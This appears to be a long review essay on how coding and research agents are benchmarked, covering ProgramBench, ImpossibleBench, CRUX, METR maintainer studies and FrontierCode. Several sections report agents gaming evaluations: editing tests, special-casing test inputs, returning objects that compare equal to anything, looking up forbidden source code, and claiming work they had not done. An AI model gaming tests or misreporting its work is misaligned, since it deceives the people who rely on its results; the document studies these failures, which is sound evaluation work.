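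But the agents made little effort compared with the size of the work. Yang and colleagues guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or months, though they didn't test this. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per task, and GPT-5.4 spent 33 cents. The limits rarely stopped them. In 98.1% of runs, the agents chose to submit their work, either because they wrongly believed they had finished or because they gave up.

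*What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) reports an experiment on this problem by Factory, which makes the coding agent Droid. Factory chose 24 of the hardest ProgramBench tasks, including rebuilding gdal, a tool for processing map data. On that task, a single agent wrote 17,000 lines of code and stopped after reproducing 36% of the program's behaviour.

Factory then gave the same model three roles. A validator studied the original program and wrote checks before any coding began. An implementer wrote the new program without seeing those checks, and an orchestrator reported the main faults to the implementer and decided when to stop. This setup produced 115,000 lines of code and reproduced 90% of gdal's behaviour.

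The comparison exaggerates the benefit of separate roles. Factory didn't give the two setups equal computing time, and with Fable 5 it lists 8.5 hours for single agents and 96 for teams. Each result comes from one run, and another single-agent run on gdal reached 58.5%. The teams also scored zero on ProgramBench's main measure, because none of their 24 programs passed every test. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail in one setup and come close to succeeding in another.

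### Whether the tests are fair

The post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some of the benchmark's tests cover behaviour that an agent could not reasonably discover. Its example is seqtk, a tool for working with biological sequences. The tests for seqtk use two subcommands that don't appear in the documentation given to the agent being tested. The agent that wrote the tests knew that these subcommands were undocumented.

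Yang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that every task is solvable because, for any behaviour that a test checks, the agent can run the same command on the original program and see what it does. They also report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented subcommand.

The seqtk example contradicts that audit. It also exposes a weakness in the argument, because an agent can run a command only if it knows or guesses the name. One of the two names, `kfreq`, has five letters, so an agent could in theory find it by trying all 11.9 million five-letter combinations, which would take about 3.3 hours at 1,000 attempts per second. But that would have little to do with programming, and Yang and colleagues say they don't want to encourage blind guessing.

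Factory found a similar problem. It says it dropped some candidate tasks from its experiment because a score depended on a single undocumented setting. One failed test fails the whole task, so even one undocumented requirement can make a task practically unsolvable.

But undiscoverable behaviour can't explain most of the failures. On 97% of tasks, even Opus 4.7 failed more than 5% of the tests. Critics would have to find many more cases like seqtk to show that unfair tests were the main reason for the failures.

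The post suggests giving more weight to important behaviour, letting agents see some of the tests, and checking whether software that depends on the program still works with the new version. A reader added that in one task, about 10% of the tests were marked as failing on the original program. The scorer ignores those tests, which makes this less of a concern.

Agents did much better on similar work in MirrorCode, rebuilding most of its programs perfectly at least once. But those agents could see many of the tests and had larger budgets, and the designers had screened out unfair programs. Yang and colleagues note that the four programs in MirrorCode's preview seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild. They chose not to screen this way because they think deciding which behaviour is meaningful is too subjective. The two benchmarks differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't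 show which difference matters most.

Success on ProgramBench is open to question too. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task, cmatrix, which displays an animation in the terminal. GPT-5.5 solved it at two effort settings, in C at one and Python at the other. Two days earlier, Cheng (2026), in *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, had complained that most of cmatrix's tests check command-line options. The few that cover the animation check only that something happened, so a program might pass without reproducing the animation properly.

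Cheating can also produce false successes. In a trial with internet access, a panel of nine model judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models tested, mostly because the agents had looked up the source code, which the instructions forbade. Yang and colleagues therefore blocked internet access in the main test, but Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later reported reward hacking even without internet access.

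### How quickly the scores rise

Yang also helped create SWE-bench. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), he recalled people saying that SWE-bench seemed impossible when it came out. The table compares its early scores with those of three newer benchmarks. The June 2026 figures come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the August figure comes from Luan's chart of public results.

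| Benchmark | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1.96% in 2023 | 95.0% in June 2026, on the Verified tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% eight months later |
| Vibe Code Bench (building web applications) | Below 20% in late 2025 | 90.35% in June 2026 |
| ProgramBench | 0 of 200 tasks solved at release in May 2026 | 2 solved by late August |

These rises are only partly due to ability. Some of the points on SWE-bench Pro came from broken tasks, and the first SWE-bench score came from a model that wasn't working as an agent. But the gains are too large to dismiss, and they show that a score near zero is a poor predictor of what agents will be unable to do a year later.

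Models have progressed faster on ProgramBench than its two solved tasks suggest. By August, at least one public entry had passed 95% of the tests on about a quarter of the programs. The best public score on seqtk in Luan's chart is 81.4%, which is consistent with the complaint about seqtk's hidden commands but doesn't prove it.

All-or-nothing scoring can hide this kind of progress and then make it look sudden. Suppose a program has 770 independent tests. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each one will pass them all only 0.04% of the time. At 99.9%, it will pass them all 46% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, since one missing feature can make dozens of them fail, so the real change would be less abrupt, but an agent can still improve a great deal before its official score moves.

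Yang guessed in the interview that a model would solve 80% of ProgramBench in a year to a year and a half. He expected the remaining tasks to take longer because programs such as FFmpeg support so many formats and options.

Nearly every task is still unsolved, so evaluators have to compare agents by partial scores. But Yang and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably measure how much of a program works. Vetto, which made its own version of ProgramBench, says it wants tasks that allow partial progress but don't award most of the points for copying a shallow interface.

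### Open problems with answers a machine can check

In the same interview, Yang described five levels of benchmark. The first three cover work people can do. He put ProgramBench at level four because people wrote the original programs but took far more time than the agents have. Level five covers problems nobody has solved, which he said seemed more like science fiction to him.

The interview appeared in June. By August, Luan could list machine-checked proofs of long-open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős among the past year's results. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems.

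In a machine-checked proof, the agent writes every step in a formal language, and a program verifies that each step follows from the last. This avoids most of the problems with ProgramBench. The agent can't have looked up a proof that didn't exist, and it can't satisfy a sound checker with a proof that works only for certain examples. A success is almost certainly genuine once people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

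A proof like this is partly evidence of coding ability, because the agent has to write in a strict formal language, read the checker's error messages and revise until no errors remain. In a long proof, it also has to keep many definitions and intermediate results consistent, much as a programmer does in a large program.

But a proof only has to establish one exact statement. It can be correct even if it is slow to check and hard to read, while a program with the same faults may be useless. According to Luan, mathematical problems have compact, stable criteria for success, but a software specification doesn't usually list everything someone must run and compare before the work is finished. The single agent that tried to rebuild gdal wrote solid code but stopped with most of the program missing, whereas a proof checker would have immediately rejected a proof with missing steps.

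Some other open problems are closer to programming, such as the new bounds on decades-old combinatorial problems that Luan mentions. An agent can often improve such a bound by writing a program that searches for a better arrangement, and a short program can then check the result. An improved bound is good evidence that the agent can write effective search code, but not that it can build software other people can use and maintain.

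Solved problems also don't reveal a success rate, because developers rarely publish the problems their models failed to solve. A correct proof doesn't show how much of the work the agent did, either. OpenAI's word "helped", for instance, could mean anything from contributing one useful idea to producing nearly the whole argument.

### Tests that no honest agent can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents cheat when they can't succeed honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests so that they contradicted the instructions.

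Each task has two versions. In the one-off version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second test requires a different answer for the same input. Agents could read and edit the tests and make up to ten submissions. The instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong. An agent that follows these instructions should score 0%.

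GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input, or that counted calls to a function so it could return different outputs for the same input. Another method was to return an object that compared as equal to anything.

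These cheating rates depend heavily on the setup, so they don't measure a fixed trait of the model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

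The benchmark measures a mixture of willingness and ability to cheat, so when an agent fails the tests, we can't tell whether it was unwilling to cheat or unable to. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but that may only be because the agents didn't know what the tests required.

A model that passes an impossible task may not always have cheated. The researchers checked that a task was impossible by confirming that the original human fix failed the new tests, but this doesn't rule out every other honest solution. In one SWE-bench example, the tests require the same error message to match both "random_attr" and "prop". A message that mentioned both names would pass, and some programmers might find it more helpful than the original. Cases like this could make the cheating rates slightly too high.

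The models in the study date from 2025, but the behaviour has not disappeared. Redwood Research describes an OpenAI experiment in July 2026 in which many agents that were mistakenly given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. This also matters to benchmark designers, because agents that cheat will score higher if a suite contains broken tasks that honest agents can't pass.

ImpossibleBench can also test how well a model judge detects cheating, because nearly every pass involves a shortcut. Judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the longer and more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

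## Who can judge open-ended work

No program can settle whether an app, a system design or a research paper is good in the way a proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct. Judging such work means deciding separately whether it is correct, whether it is good and whether it is new. For example, an agent's program for planning delivery routes is correct if vans can actually drive the routes, good if the routes are short and other programmers can maintain the code, and new if its method differs from known ones. A program can have one of these qualities without the others, so a single grade can hide which ones it lacks.

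Evaluators without an answer key can write a rubric (a list of specific conditions), ask experts, use a model judge, or see whether an outside body such as a conference or an app store accepts the work.

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Missing parts, broken rules, claims that contradict the records | Faults and merits that nobody anticipated |
| Expert reviewers | Poor choices, and known methods presented as new | Errors in code they have no time to read |
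| Model judge | Many specific faults, even in long logs | Which faults matter most |
| Outside body | Whether the work meets someone's real requirements | Defects outside those requirements, such as the broken sound switch in the app Apple approved |

Evaluators often combine these methods, for example by having a model judge apply an expert's rubric. Two studies from the second half of 2026 tried different combinations on research projects that agents carried out largely by writing and running code.

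### Authors grade answers to their own questions

For CRUX's second study, published in August, Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the authors' findings, and the graders had already spent months on the same problems.

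The first question was whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, can be broken down into traits that researchers can control by changing the model's internal numbers. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for a model like TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a change in the data made the model less accurate, but not when the change was harmless.

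Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, the scaffold from the App Store experiment. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for graphics processors, and full internet access. They could get reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the researchers granted after both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject". The researchers also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked for clearer rewrites of both papers.

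| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, criticised its choice of traits, measures and data. For example, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which could make the method look more effective than it was. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

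Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes of failure in the logs:

- **Poor judgement about what is publishable.** The agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented these weak negative results as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When reviews criticised the design of an experiment, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of designing a better one.
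- **Failure to abandon dead ends.** The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.
- **Poor use of time and money.** The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

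### What the agents could do

The agents handled nearly all the engineering on their own. They debugged rented graphics processors, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. They didn't get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, although most of the 12 co-authors who made predictions before the study had expected them to. The literature reviews also impressed the reviewers, who thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

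The agents were good at turning a plan into working code but bad at choosing the plan and noticing when it had failed. A definition of coding ability that includes all of these skills is more useful to anyone who wants to hand over a whole project, but research is a demanding test of it. Most software doesn't have to contain a new idea, so poor judgement about what NeurIPS would publish doesn't matter much for an ordinary programming job. But forgetting instructions, wasting a budget and sticking with a failed approach could ruin a software project too.

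One of Nguyen's complaints is that the agent wrote its own version of an existing method to compare against, although the original code was public. Nguyen asked for a check that the two versions performed equally well. Programmers often have to decide whether to reuse code or write their own. A test suite wouldn't normally penalise an agent for rewriting something it could have downloaded, but a colleague reviewing the code might.

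### How far to trust the grades

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The new agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset to test on, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, although it covered only one of the two questions.

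The graders are a bigger concern because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions, and were co-authors of the study. One member of CRUX's core team also co-wrote the original TabPFN paper. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Africa added that this wouldn't go in a real review, but such a preference could still affect a score.

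Bias may have lowered the agents' scores by a point or so, but it probably didn't turn publishable papers into clear rejections. Many of the criticisms are specific enough for other experts to check, and the agents' own AI reviewers raised several of the same ones. A fairer test would mix the agents' papers with papers that human researchers wrote in the same six days, and give them all to reviewers who didn't know which were which. Without that comparison, the scores show that the agents fell short of a NeurIPS paper that took months, but not how they compare with a researcher given the same six days.

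### Conditions set in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) involved experts before the agents started work. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The scientists also described what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their proposals and criteria into instructions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits to them.

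In one task, the agent must find a way to choose measurements that reconstructs unknown functions faster than existing methods. An early version called for an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version defines the best outcome as success on at least four of the five. Success means matching the existing methods' final accuracy with at most half the measurements. A judge can check this without knowing in advance what the winning method will be.

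The rubrics cover three conditions, all of which the agents can read before they start:

- **Integrity:** the paper's claims match the code and the logs.
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied everything the task requires.
- **Sufficiency:** the results meet the scientist's standard.

Nine agents attempted every task, with no time limit. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed at least three times. None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. A reviewer who read only the paper would miss many of these faults, so judges need the code and logs as well.

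The score of zero exaggerates how far the agents were from success, because one failed item was enough to fail a condition. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, passed 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the rest. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions. The missing items included dated plans and training logs, which help others trust a result but don't determine whether the idea is good. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets.

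Lee and colleagues' rubric catches careless mismatches as well as deliberate misrepresentation, so the 114 integrity failures aren't a count of attempts to deceive, either. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when they studied the same model. They had looked for agents that misrepresented their work to get a better grade. In the CRUX study, the main agent had instructions to check its subagents' work and caught five invented or misreported results before they reached the final paper.

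Lee and colleagues inspected the logs of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 were complete. A test suite with its own list of required outputs would have caught this ordinary programming mistake.

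### Where rubrics and model judges fall short

Lee and colleagues also tested the grading. They gave scientists papers by three of the agents, without naming the agent, and asked about each paper's success, weaknesses and overall quality. They then split the scientists' answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the model judge agreed with it.

| What the scientists judged | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the model judge agreed |
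|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the goal they had set | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
| Its major weaknesses | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Its quality and impact compared with their own paper | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The method worked well for conditions that the scientists had specified but missed about half of their criticisms of quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the paper's own method. The rubric covered this, but the model judge gave the paper a good mark for comparing its method with several others and missed that the comparisons failed to support the argument.

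Because this check starts from the scientists' criticisms, it can't reveal faults that the model judge reported and a scientist would have dismissed. It also provides little evidence that the judge would recognise a good submission, since nearly all of them were poor. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own submissions, which received the highest marks. It may have deserved them, but a judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

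The choice of judge can greatly affect how consistent the grades are. When Lee and colleagues had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times each, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%. A strict pass mark requires a consistent judge, though consistency doesn't guarantee that the grades are right.

The AI reviewers in the CRUX study also had trouble prioritizing. They pointed out serious faults, such as the personas agent hand-picking its traits, but listed them alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Over 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but this doesn't show good judgement, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

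### How often experts agree

Human experts' judgments also vary. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

These two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and 12 of those are the same, each rejects half of the papers the other accepts, and they disagree on 24 papers in total. If both had chosen their 24 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 36. Peer review is therefore better than chance, but a single acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good, and even weaker if a developer submits many AI-written papers and announces only the successes.

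Experts may agree even less about plans than about finished work. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared each of 60 model-written proposals with one derived from a published paper. They could prefer either proposal or call a tie. All three gave the same answer in only 5% to 12% of cases, depending on the criterion. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed about 11% of the time.

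*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores to make the labels more reliable. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched an independent colleague's only 53% of the time. Afterward, the figure was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

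The final benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. That estimate applies to these unusually clear cases, not to research proposals in general.

Discussion helps most when a disagreement is due to a mistake. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More careful reading won't resolve a further 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty.

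The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so 60% is barely better than chance. Some models' choices changed substantially when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

The experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that either the experts or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If the reader is right, the benchmark partly measures how well models predict first impressions, and the labels could be wrong even where the experts agree.

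Model judges do much better on everyday questions. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a model judge and a native speaker compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness in English, Korean and Chinese. They chose the same winner in 88% to 93% of the cases where neither called a tie. Leaving out ties removes many of the hardest cases, but the gap with TASTE is still large. A model judge that works well for chatbot answers may therefore be close to useless for deciding which research project is worth doing.

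Judging software probably falls somewhere in between. Running a program settles many questions of correctness, but judging whether its design is sensible is more like judging the quality of research. Longer work is also harder to judge. In ImpossibleBench, model judges caught most of the cheating on short programming problems but much less of it on longer ones. More direct evidence comes from maintainers who review agents' patches and from tests on a company's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports one such test, in which no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

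### Scoring originality

A reviewer has to know what already exists, including unpublished work, to judge whether a solution is new. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 2/4 for originality because the alarm it recommended seemed to be one of two existing methods, or part of one. The agent's choice of signals inside the model was new, but Nguyen had already tried those signals and found that they don't work. A search of published papers might have found the existing methods, but it couldn't have found Nguyen's failed attempts.

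Originality needs its own score because new work can be bad. Africa gave the personas paper 3/4 for originality and 2/6 overall, since the approach seemed new but the experiments were poor. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes EUREKA-Bench, an internal OpenAI test in which models develop methods for prediction problems in biology, such as working out what an enzyme does. The test measures how accurately each method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and grades the method's novelty separately.

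Evaluators could score programs in a similar way. An automatic test could confirm that a file-compression program restores every file exactly and measure how much space it saves. Specialists could then compare its method with known ones, as Lattner did when he recognised LLVM's design in Claude's compiler. With two scores, a strange method that saves no space can't beat a conventional one that works well. The novelty score would still depend on how much the specialists know, so it would be more useful if they had to name the closest existing method and explain the difference, so that others could check their reasoning.

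Specialists should judge the finished program, not the agent's plan for it. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang in which ideas from language models lost most of their apparent novelty once people carried them out. A plan can sound original because it leaves out the difficult details, which an agent may then fill in with standard methods.

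## Whether either kind of score predicts useful work

Most people who look up a coding agent's score want to know how much useful work it would do for them. METR has twice checked whether scores predict this by taking code that automatic tests had already scored and showing it to the people who would have to maintain it. Cognition and Epoch AI instead wrote down what they would expect from a good engineer or employee and graded agents against that.

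### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, is mostly of historical interest now, because it tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent with the maintainers' tests, which were hidden from the agent, and excluded runs in which the agent had found the human fix on GitHub.

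The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that the projects could merge (accept into their main code) without substantial extra work. The four patches that had passed every test all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of those four had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one didn't do its core job correctly. METR estimated that patches like these would take 26 minutes to fix on average, about a third of the time the original work took.

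Apart from errors in core functionality, most of these faults were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. In this small sample, the tests were a fair guide to whether the code worked, but not to whether the rest of the job was finished. However, METR's own staff reviewed the patches, and both projects have stricter standards than most software needs.

A patch that nobody would merge can still be useful. METR estimated that the average patch, including those that failed the tests, would take 42 minutes to fix, 36 minutes less than the maintainers spent writing the original. But the tasks came from METR's randomised trial of AI tools, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. The repair estimates are rough and may leave out the time a developer spends instructing the agent and reading its work.

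### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better-designed study ("PR" is short for pull request). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers used GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or requested changes.

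The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Most of the rejected human fixes must have been close to acceptable, because the maintainers rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

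After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below those from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, for instance, and METR removed leftover debugging files before the review. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could be quite different for today's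 agents.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task. This is weak support for the assumption, because the exact 95% interval for one in 27 extends to 19% and METR didn't choose the patches at random. Aggarwal and Hu found many failed patches that passed once they relaxed the tests, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's estimate.

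In an appendix, METR converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second according to the tests and joint last according to the maintainers. METR warns that these horizons are unstable because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary little in length, and it is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizons. But the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches fit GPT-5's lower rank, since its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

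The table also suggests that no single discount would convert a test score into a maintainer's score. The tests overstate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon about 2 times, Sonnet 4.5's about 6 times and GPT-5's about 20 times. These ratios are imprecise, because the shortest horizons are only a few minutes and METR rounded them, but they differ too much to support a rule such as "halve the score".

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted maintainer score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

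### Turning maintainers' judgement into criteria

Having maintainers read every patch is slow, and someone has to pay them again for each new model. Cognition tries to avoid this in its FrontierCode benchmark by recording their judgement in advance. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote detailed grading criteria. An agent's score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. Some criteria are blocking, and an agent that fails any of these gets zero for the task.

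Suppose a request describes a bug in the code that imports customer records, and the code that exports them has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the import code might meet criteria worth 90% of the marks, but it scores zero if fixing both is a blocking criterion. Cognition calls criteria like this "thoroughness" criteria. They cover requirements that an agent should be able to work out from the instructions and the existing code, even if they are unstated. Other criteria reflect preferences that programmers rarely spell out, such as reusing existing components and writing tests that would catch real bugs.

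Cognition contrasts this with a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the agent must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features the agent can leave out, describe the hidden tests and require a speedup of at least 5,000 times. The programming is demanding, but the agent doesn't have to guess what anyone wants.

Version 2.0 of FrontierCode, from October 2026, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Every model scored lower, but the drops varied widely.

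| Model | Version 1.1 (rank) | Version 2.0 (rank) | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1) | 45.5% (1) | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2) | 42.8% (2) | 20% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3) | 23.9% (6) | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4) | 28.6% (3) | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5) | 26.3% (4) | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6) | 24.3% (5) | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7) | 17.7% (8) | 60% |
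| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8) | 19.3% (7) | 56% |

SWE-2 fell three places, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash swapped. Otherwise the order stayed the same. The two orders can be compared with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the number of places each one moved. SWE-2 moved three places and five other models moved one each, so Σd² is 9 + 5 = 14. With eight models, ρ is 1 − 84/504, or 0.83. This correlation is high, but eight models are too few to measure it precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97.

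The gaps between the models' scores changed more than their ranking. On version 1.1, SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra, and a company might reasonably have chosen SWE-2 if it was cheaper. On version 2.0, it was 18.9 points behind. Like GPT-5.2's low score on SWE-EVO, SWE-2's drop has several possible explanations, because Cognition changed the projects, the size of the tasks and the grading at the same time.

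The table shows how much a score can depend on which tasks and criteria the designers choose, even when experienced maintainers are involved throughout. It doesn't compare automatic tests with human judgement, because both versions use maintainers' criteria. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding faults in unusual cases. Some of the accepted human changes might therefore lose marks too, as they did with METR's maintainers.

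Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and says in introducing the benchmark that its experience with Devin shows how often models still need human help. It therefore has a commercial interest in how people measure that problem. Independent maintainers wrote the criteria, which gives some protection against bias, but Cognition chose the projects and the weights.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

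An employer can also give agents the tasks its staff already do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argued for doing this regularly, partly because existing benchmarks repeatedly had the same limitations. Anson Ho, the researcher who wrote it, gave agents tasks from his own job, and they failed every one, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

In October 2026, Epoch AI extended the idea to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to its newsletter, each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch AI graded the results against the standards it applies to its own staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could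 safely hand the task over to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the models did 65% of the job, because the missing items may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person would have to notice that mistake and repeat the experiment, which could take longer than running it properly the first time.

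The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. Only part of the study is about coding ability, and it is more informative about the decisions around the code, such as what to measure and whether a result makes sense.

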